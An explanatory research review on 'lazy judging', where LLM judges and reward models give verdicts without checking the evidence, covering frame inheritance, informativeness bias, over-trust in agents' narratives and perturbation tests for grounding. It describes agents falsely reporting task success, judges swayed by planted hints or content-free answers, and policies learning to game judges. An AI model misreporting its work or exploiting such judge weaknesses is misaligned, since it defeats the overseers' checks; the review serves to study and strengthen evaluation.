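# Lazy judging: why AI judges give verdicts without checking the evidence, and which fixes help

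## What is lazy judging?

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other language models. Researchers and companies use judges to rank models, sort training data and supply the reward signal in training, because there is too much text for people to read. Lazy judging is when a judge doesn't base its verdict on the work it grades, even if the verdict is right.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that a reader can check by hand. A user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, based on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Response A gave four slogans with hashtags, but it never named the product, and its first slogan was 119 characters long. Response B gave three slogans, labelled in a heading as under 100 characters. All three named Tips and kept to the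 limit, though they left out the "in advance" idea. Human experts preferred B.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, judged the same pair and both picked B, so they score the same on agreement with the experts' choice. But o3 found three of the four reasons the experts gave, while o3-mini found none. o3's reasons included that at least two of A's slogans were 110 to 120 characters long, that A left out the product name, and that B omitted "in advance" but followed the other instructions better. o3-mini wrote that B presents its slogans as "Under 100 Characters" while A mentions no count, that B's emoji add appeal, and that B labels its options clearly.

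B's heading happened to be true, but it is only the response's description of itself, and o3-mini's reason would read the same if the slogans were 150 characters long. o3-mini may have counted the characters without mentioning it, since a list of reasons is imperfect evidence of what a model did.

### Judges, reward models and where the verdicts go

Before language models could do this work, evaluators used human graders or automatic metrics. Human graders understood what they read, but they were slow and expensive and often disagreed. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure the overlap between an output and a reference text, were cheap but handled open-ended answers badly. An AI judge offers some of a human grader's understanding at machine speed. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes basic judging as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is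 the thing to grade, C is the context that comes with it (such as a reference answer or a rubric, which is a set of criteria), and ŷ is the verdict. The judge has only x, C and what it learned in training to base its verdict on.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one, as with the slogans. In single-response, or pointwise, grading, it gives one response a score or a pass or fail. In either format, accuracy can make a judge that checks nothing look better than it is. A coin toss gets half of all pairwise choices right. A pointwise judge that passes everything is right whenever the response is good, so its accuracy can be high on a strong model's output. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) replaces plain accuracy with a measure that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct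 and on incorrect answers.

A reward model gives verdicts that developers use as the reward when they train another model, called the policy. A scalar reward model reads a response and outputs a single number. A generative reward model writes text before giving its verdict. For example, the one in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drafts criteria for the case at hand, decides under each criterion whether response A wins, B wins or they tie, and then names an overall winner. Both types can ignore the content they grade, but the generative type at least leaves a rationale, the judge's written reasons for its verdict, that somebody can compare with the work.

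The harm an unchecked verdict does depends on how it is used. On a benchmark, it can rank models in the wrong order. In data filtering, it lets bad examples into a training set or throws out good ones. It does more damage as a reward in reinforcement learning, because the policy adapts to whatever earns a high score. If a judge gives credit for the heading "Under 100 Characters", the policy is rewarded for writing that heading, however long the slogans are. Elasky and colleagues point out that endorsing a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one, because it teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward.

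### What makes a verdict grounded

A verdict is grounded if it depends on the relevant facts in the judged content and would change if those facts changed. Lazy judging is reaching a verdict that isn't grounded. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about motive. It applies to individual verdicts, so the same judge may ground one and not the next. A lazy verdict is also different from a wrong one. A judge that tries to count the characters and miscounts is wrong but not lazy, because it checked the relevant fact. o3-mini's stated reasons, by contrast, lead to the right answer but rely on the wrong evidence.

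The amount of visible work is also a poor guide to whether a judge checked the evidence. In one case from Elasky and colleagues, the task was to write a program that builds a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. For three nodes, this is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The submitted program rejected only totals below *n*, so for three nodes it accepted 3 and 4, which are impossible. The judge, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, traced the sample inputs from the problem statement and one trivial two-node case, made a table full of tick marks, and declared the program correct. The program failed six of ten hidden tests. The judge had traced some inputs, but none that could have exposed the fault. The transcript review calls this "verification theater".

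Sometimes a party with an interest in the answer chooses what the judge checks. In a grid puzzle from the same experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 judged a proposed answer alongside a defence written by the model that had produced it. The defence described the grid as four copies of the input, two of them mirrored. The judge accepted that description and compared the same cells that the defence had compared. In the proposed answer, 165 of the 400 cells were wrong. One of the puzzle's training examples contradicts the description, but the judge never tested the description on that example.

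### Three things that look similar

A systematic bias is a tendency that appears across many verdicts, such as favouring an answer because of its place in the prompt (position bias) or because it is longer (length bias). Lazy judging concerns what a particular verdict is based on. The two often occur together because a judge that has not checked the content must decide on some other basis, and a familiar preference is enough. However, a judge can check everything and still be biased.

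Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, document an awkward case of this. They gave judges tools for inspecting an AI agent's work, such as running code or querying a database, and added a false hint about the outcome to the prompt. They then looked at correct verdicts that the hint had turned into wrong ones. For two Claude judges, 67% and 75% of these reversals followed one pattern: the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then ruled the other way to match the hint. Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. They distinguish it from under-investigation, in which the judge searches less than it otherwise would and stops at the first sign that agrees with the hint, and from fabrication, in which it invents support. (A panel of three models assigned the categories, so the percentages are approximate.)

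Something similar can happen without a hint. Judges in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) listed the evidence for and against a claim and then had to rule on it. On most of the claims where a judge wrongly took one side, it had written down the counterevidence in the same exchange. These verdicts are still ungrounded under the definition above, because they do not follow the evidence. But "lazy" is a poor word for these judges, and telling them to look harder would not address the problem.

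Inability is also different from lazy judging, because the judge lacks a skill or perception that it needs. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, show how to distinguish inability from not checking. Their judges are vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In one example, the question is what a park is called, and the photograph does not show the name. One answer says so, while the other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge preferred the answer with the invented name. But when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the image does not reveal the name. Zou and colleagues report that this happens often, so in those cases at least, the judge had the ability but did not use it.

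The tree program is a similar case. After a second model objected that the program's lower bound was too low, the same judge derived the correct bound, built its own test and reversed its verdict. The judge could follow the argument and carry out the check, but it is less clear whether it could have found the objection without help.

Other cases are harder to classify. In another transcript from Elasky and colleagues, the same Qwen judge condemned a correct program for a bug that the line directly above the supposed fault rules out, then produced two contradictory traces of the same input. The judge may have been unable to trace the program reliably, or it may have written down what a trace usually looks like. The transcript doesn't show which, but it does show that ungrounded verdicts can be harsh as well as lenient.

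A judge may also fail to check the evidence because it never received it, which is the fault of whoever set up the evaluation. Suppose an agent reports that it has updated a set of database records. Its log may look correct even if the database is wrong, and a judge that sees only the log cannot detect the error. Similarly, a judge cannot check the dosage in a medical answer against current prescribing information if it has neither the document nor the knowledge. You et al. call this the closed-world limit, meaning that the pair (x, C) lacks information the verdict needs.

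A judge that lacks the relevant evidence can still decline to rule, or it can rule anyway. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested this on 300 factual claims by replacing the relevant evidence with passages written for other claims. Both judges mostly held back, but the one with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite ruling on 43 claims, and the one with 27 billion did so on 21. Of those rulings, 27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21 matched the reference label. Some of the matches may have come from facts the models remembered from training and others from luck, but none can have come from the relevant evidence, because the judges did not have it.

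### Why the verdict alone does not separate them

A judge may output "B is better" because it counted characters, was swayed by the heading, always prefers the second response, or guessed, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. Measuring accuracy over many verdicts helps less than one might expect, because superficial features often go together with quality. On one of Zou and colleagues' benchmarks, people preferred the less informative of the two answers in 32% of pairs, where "informative" means rich in detail and explanation, whether true or not. A rule that always picks the more informative answer would therefore be right 68% of the time without using the images. The six judges that Zou and colleagues ran on this benchmark both with and without images scored between 56% and 67% with the images available. Those scores could come from judges that look carefully but often make mistakes,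 or from judges that hardly look at the images.

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows that a judge can reach any level of accuracy without its verdicts responding at all to the relevant content of the image, so accuracy does not guarantee any grounding.

So the test has to involve something other than the original verdict. Swapping the order of two responses exposes position bias. Asking the judge model the underlying question directly gives some idea of what it can do, and supplying the missing document shows whether its absence was the obstacle. The obvious test for lazy judging itself is to change a relevant fact and see whether the verdict changes, but this can also mislead. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that if someone edits an image and the verdict stays the same, the judge may have ignored the image, or it may have looked and failed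 to make out the edit.

### What researchers call it

"Lazy judging" is a plain description, not an established technical term. Brown and colleagues use similar wording when they ask whether a judge is "simply being lazy", meaning that it rules after little investigation. Other work uses "lazy" differently. *LazyReview* is a dataset about "lazy thinking" by human peer reviewers, and *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) uses "lazy agent" for a model that contributes nothing to a joint task or just copies its partner.

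Research on AI judges uses several terms for different parts of the problem. A "shortcut" is a superficial cue that a judge relies on instead of checking the evidence. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) calls a shortcut hidden when the cue shifts the verdict but the judge's rationale never mentions it. One such cue is a label that attributes a response to a human or to a language model. Chen and colleagues use "post-hoc rationalisation" for a generative reward model that picks a winner by length or style and then fills in criteria to justify the choice. They trace this to training that rewards only the final choice. Zou and colleagues use "judge without seeing" for judges that have an image but barely use it.

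The most confusing name is "deceptive alignment", which Wang and colleagues use for a reward model that predicts the right label for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually means that a model has its own goals, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that training won't change those goals. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced it in that sense in 2019. Wang and colleagues' version doesn't require such a strategy, only a superficial cue that predicts the label well enough. When o3-mini praises a heading, that isn't evidence that the model was hiding anything.

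## What shows that judges reach verdicts without checking?

Most judges write out some reasoning before they give a verdict, so the simplest way to see whether they check is to read it. Elasky and colleagues read the reasoning of five judges that each had to decide whether a stronger model's answer was right. Three judged solutions to competition programming problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct. The other two judged answers to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles where the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

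Each judge worked in four formats. In the first it saw only the problem and the answer. In the second it also read a defence by the proposer, the model that had produced the answer. In the third it read a single opening statement from a critic, a separate model that could agree or disagree with the proposer, and in the fourth it read the critic's comments as part of a full debate. A reviewing model then answered a fixed set of questions about each transcript, such as whether the judge had derived anything for itself and whether it had relied on what the participants said. Elasky and colleagues used these responses to sort the judges' reasoning into four modes.

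### Verification, shortcuts, frame inheritance and rationalisation

To verify an answer, the judge does work of its own. It rederives the puzzle's rule from the examples, traces the program, builds a counterexample, or solves the problem itself and compares results. After reading the critic's objection, the judge of the tree program verified the program with an input that neither the proposer nor the critic had used.

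A shortcut is a verdict that relies on the transcript without checking its claims. For example, a judge takes a shortcut if it repeats the proposer's claim that the program handles empty input as one of its own findings, without tracing that case. It also takes a shortcut if it goes along with the proposer and the critic because they agree, or if it gives a verdict of a few words with nothing to support it.

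Frame inheritance is harder to spot because the judge may do a lot of checking. The judge accepts the proposer's account of the problem and tests the answer against that account instead of the problem itself. One example is the judge that checked a grid against the proposer's false description of it.

In rationalisation, the judge builds an argument for a wrong verdict. In one transcript, gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, judged a program that prints 4 when the input is 0. The correct output is 1, and the critic had pointed to this input. The judge answered with a table in which the program has a special case for 0 and prints 1, but the code has no such special case. The judge dismissed the objection and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

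When gpt-oss-20B read the proposer's defence, the reviewer found shortcuts in 74% of the model's errors and verification in 35%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some transcripts must have shown both.

### How often each mode occurred

gpt-oss-20B and the even smaller Qwen3-4B had taken a shortcut in 92–100% of the cases where they accepted a faulty program. On the puzzles, where the judges were Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, 89–100% of wrong acceptances involved frame inheritance, whatever the format. For Qwen3.5-35B, the third judge of code, the share was 9–51%, depending on the format. In 35–70% of wrong acceptances on code, the judge showed a narrower version of the same habit and ran only the test cases that the proposer or critic had already put in the transcript.

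The reviewer found rationalisation in 67–100% of wrong rejections, typically because the judge had derived a slightly wrong rule and then used it to reject a correct grid. Because such a judge did try to check, many of these rejections are not cases of lazy judging. Elasky and colleagues describe judges that wrongly accept an answer as doing too little work, and those that wrongly reject one as doing the wrong work.

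A judge can also reach the right verdict without adequate checking. The reviewer called 30–75% of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections of bad programs "lucky", depending on the format, because the judge had not done the work to justify them. The table shows the share of all correct verdicts, both acceptances and rejections, in which the judge did verify something.

| Judge | Task | Answer alone | With proposer's defence | With critic's opening | Full debate |
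|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The first three judges checked before nearly all of their correct verdicts, though Gemini 3 Flash did so somewhat less often when it had no critic. The last two checked much less once they had a critic's opinion. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67% to 16%, but the share of all answers it judged wrongly rose only from 16.7% when it saw the answer alone to 18.0% when it also saw the critic's opening. Tracking only its accuracy would not have revealed that it had mostly stopped checking.

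### How far to trust the labels

Claude Opus did all the sorting, and no human had checked a sample of its labels when Elasky and colleagues published. They added categories as new behaviours turned up but did not relabel earlier transcripts, so the counts for rarer behaviours may be too low. For code, Claude Opus read only about 20 transcripts for each combination of judge, format and outcome (right acceptance, wrong acceptance, right rejection, wrong rejection), so a range like 30–75% comes from small samples.

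There are two further reasons for caution. The reviewer's instructions depended on the type of outcome, so they indicated whether the verdict was right before the reviewer described the reasoning. It may therefore have classified the same few lines as a check in one case and as a shortcut in another. The reviewer also comes from the same model family as one of the judges with the highest verification rates. Elasky and colleagues advise against taking the absolute percentages at face value and rely on large contrasts instead. That seems right, because a reviewer that is consistently too generous or too harsh would shift all the figures but would not by itself produce a gap between 16% and 97% in the same format on the same programming problems.

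Some of the evidence for frame inheritance doesn't depend on the reviewer. When Opus 4.5 read the proposer's defence as well as the answer, 39 of its 119 verdicts on puzzles changed from rejection to acceptance, and three changed the other way. Its wrong rejections fell from 21.0% of all puzzles to 2.5%, but its wrong acceptances rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. The defence contained useful information, since it helped the judge recognise correct grids. But it also made the judge more willing to accept incorrect ones, as one would expect if the judge was adopting the proposer's account of the rule.

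### Judges that prefer the more detailed answer

Verdicts from vision-language judges can be compared with the image being judged. Zou and colleagues found that these judges often choose the more informative of two answers even when it contradicts the image, which they call informativeness bias.

To measure it, they took pairs of answers for which people had already picked the better one. They asked GPT-4o to say which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image and with instructions to ignore correctness. Human annotators who did the same task on two samples of 100 pairs agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 94% of them. Zou and colleagues then split the pairs into those where people preferred the more informative answer and those where they preferred the less informative one. Informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on the former minus its accuracy on the latter:

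IB = accuracy when the better answer is more informative − accuracy when the better answer is less informative

A judge whose mistakes are unrelated to informativeness would score about zero, however many it made. On one benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, the scores were far from zero.

| Judge | Better answer is more informative | Better answer is less informative | Informativeness bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
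| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

Every judge did worse than chance when the better answer was the less informative one. GPT-4o still scored 66.5% overall because the more informative answer is usually the better one on this benchmark. Removing the image lowered its score by only one point. When Zou and colleagues resampled the benchmark so that the more informative answer was the worse one in half the pairs, the judges' accuracy dropped to around 55%.

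A preference for long answers explains some of the judges' bias, but most of it remains when length is controlled. Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answer with repetition and wordy phrasing, adding no new information, until the two answers were within five words of each other in length. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7.

The prompt may also account for some of this. Judging prompts of this kind typically list depth and detail as criteria alongside accuracy, so a judge that rewards detail is partly following instructions. But judges aren't told to give credit for false details, and the individual cases show them doing so.

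In one of them, the user asks for a meticulous description of a photograph of a cat on a laptop. Answer A says that a black cat with white fur around its belly is sprawled on the keyboard. Answer B gives more detail, saying that the cat has a white patch on its chest, that its ears are up, and that its fur contrasts with the silver computer, though the laptop is actually black. Phi-4-Multimodal, the least biased judge in the table, preferred B and criticised A for leaving out "the silver color of the laptop", a false detail it had taken from B.

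Zou and colleagues then had the same model describe the image before judging. It wrote that the laptop was black, then chose A and identified the silver laptop as B's mistake. As with the name of the park, the model had the ability but didn't use it in its first verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, some judges working with text similarly ruled against counterevidence they had just listed, although Phi-4-Multimodal had written nothing down before its first verdict.

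GPT-4o made a similar error with a photograph of an open book. The question was what is written at the top of the left page. One answer gave the title printed there. The other, longer answer placed that title on the right page and gave a photo caption instead. GPT-4o chose the longer answer and repeated its mistake, explaining that the image shows the title on the right page. When GPT-4o answered the question itself, it put the title on the left. This looks a lot like frame inheritance, where the judge relies on an answer's description of the picture instead of the picture itself.

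Writing a reference answer first fixed these cases but did not reliably improve accuracy. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, it cut GPT-4o's bias from 59.0 to 48.9 points and raised its accuracy on pairs where informativeness misleads from 26.3% to 31.8%. Accuracy on the other pairs fell from 85.3% to 80.7%, and because those pairs are more common, overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1%. Five of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested this way lost accuracy on that benchmark, but six of the eight gained accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

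The losses occur because a judge tends to treat its own answer as complete. When Llama-3.2-Vision-90B was asked which country was highlighted on a map, it answered New Zealand, although Australia was highlighted too. It then rejected an answer that named both countries and chose one that named only New Zealand. The judge now relied on its own incomplete answer instead of the candidates' claims, but it didn't go back to the map in either case.

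*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges across many models and datasets accepted answers with no content.

### Judges of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates software for a user by clicking, typing and running commands. A judge decides whether the agent completed the task, using screenshots and the agent's written record of its thoughts and actions. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 agent runs across websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each run as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. By default, the judge saw the last five screenshots and the whole written record.

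The researchers then changed which screenshots the judge saw. Giving it the last three, or the first one and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a point on average, but each change flipped 5–7% of individual verdicts.

Both can be true because the flips nearly cancel out. When a verdict is either pass or fail, a flip turns a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right. Suppose 61 of the 1,019 verdicts (6%) flip, and 33 become right while 28 become wrong. Accuracy then rises by five verdicts, or half a point. That change is negligible on a leaderboard, but in training 61 runs get the opposite reward, because the policy learns from each run's label separately.

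We can't conclude from this experiment that the judges ignore the screenshots, because all of these versions kept the last two screens. Another series, which varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen, always kept the last one. If the final screen shows whether the file was saved, a judge that studies it closely will give the same verdict each time. The written record may also contain the same fact as a missing screenshot, so the judge could use either.

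The flips also don't prove that the judges were looking at the screenshots. Running the same judge again on identical input, with some randomness in its choice of words, flipped 6–9% of verdicts. The main runs used no such randomness, so the new screenshots probably did cause the flips, but a borderline verdict can flip after almost any small change to the input, even one irrelevant to the task. Settling the question would require removing the decisive screenshot or altering what it shows.

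Removing text had a much larger effect. Without the agent's thoughts and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts flipped, well above the random variation. Removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and flipped 11.6% of verdicts. Sun and colleagues conclude that verdicts depend far more on the agent's narrative than on the screenshots. The comparison is a little uneven, because one experiment removed a whole source of evidence and the other only changed which screenshots the judge saw. The list of actions is also legitimate evidence, and what an agent typed often isn't visible in the last few screens.

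The judges' mistakes are better evidence that they trust the agent too much. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a task that the agent had left incomplete, and this was the most common error for every judge. In one example, the agent had to run `git status`, a command that reports the state of a software project. The command never appears in the terminal, but the agent's account reads as though the job was done. The judging prompt included a warning that the action history might wrongly show success.

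Judges were much less accurate on 284 runs that Sun and colleagues selected for difficulty, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 89.7% to 69.7%, and the judges averaged 52%. Since 70% of these runs are failures, a judge that rejected everything would have scored about as well as Opus 4.8. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly everything and caught only 1.5% of the failures. Some of these errors must come from inability rather than a failure to check, because the runs had misled trained people too.

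In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found the same weakness in a setting with no screenshots. In simulated customer service conversations, an agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. Five judges, each tested with five prompts, had to tell these false successes from real ones. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, or even with the full task specification. Transcripts with phrases such as "successfully" scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, whether or not the agent had done the task.

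A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. It doesn't check anything either, but has learned which phrases tend to go with failure. Its score therefore shows that the transcripts contained useful clues, but not that a careful judge could have verified every outcome. On a second benchmark, where agents operate personal apps, the best judge scored only 0.54. The judges there saw only the sequence of calls the agent had made to the apps, so they may have lacked the evidence they needed.

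### How much it depends on the judge and the task

A judge's skill at solving a task is a poor guide to whether it will verify someone else's answer. Qwen3.5-35B did check more than the weaker Qwen3-4B on the same programming problems. But Gemini 3 Flash, which solved only 12.5% of the puzzles when working alone, verified on 78–100% of its correct verdicts, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and mostly took shortcuts when a critic was present. Vision-language judges vary in a similar way. GPT-4o was more accurate overall than Phi-4-Multimodal, but its informativeness bias was twice as large.

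The high verification rates for strong judges also cover only their correct verdicts. Opus 4.5 verified on almost all of its correct verdicts, but when it accepted a wrong grid, it had nearly always adopted the proposer's framing. Qwen3.5-35B is the judge that filled a table with tick marks for the faulty tree program.

The task seems to affect which failure appears, since frame inheritance is the main failure on puzzles and shortcuts are the main failure on code. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a puzzle answer comes with a rule that looks like everything the judge needs to check, whereas with a program it is more obvious that nobody has run the missing test. That would explain the difference, but no judge in their review worked on both tasks, so it could equally come from the models.

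A judge that checks well in one setting may stop checking when something else appears to have done the check already. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. Given the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. It caught only one when the researchers added a line from an official-looking record that was missing the replacement and so listed the old standard as in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, although they still had the same details of both documents. Trusting an official record is reasonable, since it is usually right, but a judge that defers to it will pass the errors that the record misses. When warned that the record was incomplete, these three judges recovered most of the lost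 catches but also raised some false alarms.

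## How can a test show whether a verdict depends on the content?

In the experiment with replaced internet standards, Shah and colleagues kept the answer and both documents fixed and changed one line beside them, so the new line must have caused the drop in errors caught. Other tests of whether a verdict depends on the content work similarly. The tester changes one thing, works out how that should affect the correct verdict, and checks what the judge does.

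The most direct test changes a relevant fact so that the right verdict flips. Suppose a judge has to say whether response B's slogans stay within the 100-character limit. A tester could lengthen every slogan to 150 characters and leave the heading "Under 100 Characters" in place. A judge that counts should change its answer from yes to no, while a judge that relies on the heading will say yes both times.

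Verdicts can also flip when the input stays the same, as some did when Sun and colleagues reran their judges. The tester therefore needs a control, an edit that doesn't change which verdict is correct, such as a different line break between the slogans. The test gives evidence that the judge used the fact only if editing the fact changes more verdicts than the control edit does.

Software engineers have planted known defects in programs since the 1970s to see whether their tests would find them. In 2024, Sumanth Doddapaneni and colleagues applied a similar method to AI judges in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (FBI). They damaged answers in known ways and checked whether the judges detected the damage.

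### Comparing faulty items with their clean originals

A judge's recall is the share of planted faults it flags. A judge that flags a lot can have high recall without detecting anything. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) uses a simulated support desk that handles refund requests to measure how much this matters.

A scripted agent identifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or passes the case on, and then replies. Mohammadi copied correct runs of this script and planted one fault in each copy, making 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Each faulty run can therefore be compared with its correct original.

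One kind of fault adds a promise to the reply that nothing in the run supports, such as "A courier will collect the item from your address tomorrow morning." A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters judged these runs from the customer's request and the final reply alone. It flagged 25 of the 50 replies with an invented promise, a recall of 50%. But it also flagged 17 of the 50 clean originals. The difference between the two rates is the paired discrimination:

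Δ = share of faulty items flagged − share of their clean originals flagged = 0.50 − 0.34 = +0.16

The invented promise raised the flag rate by only 16 points. The other 34 points of recall were there before anyone planted a fault.

Four of the six kinds of fault don't alter the reply. If the agent issues a refund without checking eligibility, for example, the customer gets the same message as before. The reply-only judge gets the same input for the faulty run and the clean one, so it can't detect the fault. Its recall on these four kinds still ranged from 34% to 76%, with a Δ of zero on each.

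The judge flagged 74% of the runs with a skipped eligibility check but 34% of those where the agent used the wrong tool, because it tended to flag replies that announce a refund. Mohammadi could plant a skipped check only in runs that end in a refund, and the judge also flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds. The difference in recall therefore does not show that the judge is better at spotting the more serious fault. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four kinds of fault fell to 20–26%, although the content of the judge's prompts had not changed.

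The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. But its Δ on invented promises was only +0.18. It caught all eight replies that promised a voucher as an apology, but only one of the 42 that used the other three invented sentences. It seems to have been reacting to one phrase rather than comparing the reply with the evidence.

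At the other extreme, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of all 400 runs. Its recall was 99% and its Δ was about zero. Yet it named the step containing the fault in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. Its verdicts didn't separate good runs from bad ones, but the steps it named did depend on the content. Because Δ measures only the verdict, a judge with a Δ of zero may still have read the run.

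### Controls for superficial reasons

Comparison with a clean original reveals a judge that flags too much in general, but not one that reacts to something superficial that comes with the fault. For instance, a judge of outdated citations might flag any old document without working out whether a newer one had replaced it. To separate these possibilities, Shah and colleagues took 48 recorded replacements of one standard by another and, for each, wrote a faulty answer and three kinds of matching correct answer.

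| Item | What the answer cites | Right verdict | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old standard, after its replacement | Flag | |
| Successor control | The new standard, on the same date | Pass | Flagging everything |
| Date control | The old standard, before the replacement existed | Pass | Flagging old documents whatever the date |
| Decoy | An older standard that a newer one amends but does not replace | Pass | Flagging any document that has a newer neighbour |

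In a pilot run, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters flagged 42 of the 48 faults, about the same number as much stronger judges. But it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls, which contain the same answer with only the date in the question changed, so it can't have been using the date. After Shah and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt, its false alarms on the date controls fell to 5.

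The stronger judges passed nearly all the date controls but had some trouble with the decoys. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 caught 46 faults and wrongly flagged 8 decoys, while Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37 and wrongly flagged 9. Every flagged decoy had almost the same title as the newer document, which suggests that the judges treated resemblance as a sign that one document had replaced the other.

The decoys can't settle that question, because they match the faults on title but not on abstract. A replacement usually repeats much of the old standard's abstract, while an amendment usually doesn't, so a judge could tell most faults from most decoys by how similar the abstracts are. Matched controls rule out only the shortcuts that someone thought to match, and Shah and colleagues didn't think of this one until after the runs.

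A catch also counted only if the judge gave the right reason, that a newer document had replaced the cited one. This matters most when the judge has little evidence. When Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, it complained about all 24 faults in the pilot but gave the right reason for 11. Scoring by reason also keeps unrelated complaints from counting as false alarms. When Gemini saw both texts, it complained about 22 of the 48 answers that cited the new standard, but none of these complaints was about replacement.

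When the judge has a reference source, a test should also compare its score with that of a program that only looks things up in the source. Given a correct record of replacements, the four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A program that looks up each citation in the record would catch all 48, so this result can't show that the judges read the documents. To find out whether they did, Shah and colleagues removed half the links from the record and tested the judges on the faults that a lookup would now miss.

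Gemini's drop from 23 catches to 1 comes from this test. It caught only 6 of 24 when the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true, instead of "in force", so the line doesn't have to be false to cause a drop.

A judge may also miss a fault because of the verdict's format. The judges originally had no way to report that the record and the documents disagreed. When Shah and colleagues added that option, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, while GPT-5.5 used it on two and Claude on none. The new option may have prompted Gemini to look for a conflict. Still, the result shows that a judge that passes a faulty answer without comment may be able to point to the problem if the format allows it.

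### When the judge misses the edit

If editing an image doesn't change the verdict, the judge may have failed to detect the edit rather than ignored the image. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the perceptibility confound and propose a second measurement to help separate the two explanations.

Suppose a written solution to a chart question includes the claim that the tallest bar is blue, when it is really red. The tester edits the chart to make the bar blue and leaves the solution alone. The claim is now true, so the judge's verdict on it should change. As a control, the tester saves the original image again in a way that preserves its content. The first measure, the Verdict Grounding Score (VGS), compares the two:

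VGS = share of verdicts that change when the edit flips the truth − share that change under the harmless edit

VGS measures whether a judge's verdict depends on the image, not whether the verdict is correct. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, while a judge that is always right and one that is always wrong both score 1.

The second measure, the grounded-error detection rate (GEDR), uses only the original image. The judge scores two solutions, one that correctly calls the bar red and one that calls it blue. GEDR is the share of cases in which the judge scores the correct solution higher. The judge has to read the image but doesn't have to notice an edit.

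The theorem connects the two. Let π₁ be the share of original images on which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, π₂ the same share for edited images, and *n* the share of verdicts that change under the harmless edit. Under certain assumptions, GEDR = π₁ and VGS = π₂ − *n*. It follows that:

π₁ − π₂ = GEDR − VGS − *n*

The two solutions differ only in the colour they claim, so the judge prefers the correct one exactly when it reads the bar as red, which gives π₁. In the edited case, the judge sees the "blue" solution with both images. It finds that the claim doesn't match the original, and its verdict changes only if it reads the edited bar as blue, which gives π₂. The left side of the equation is therefore the drop in reading accuracy that the edit causes, and everything on the right is measurable.

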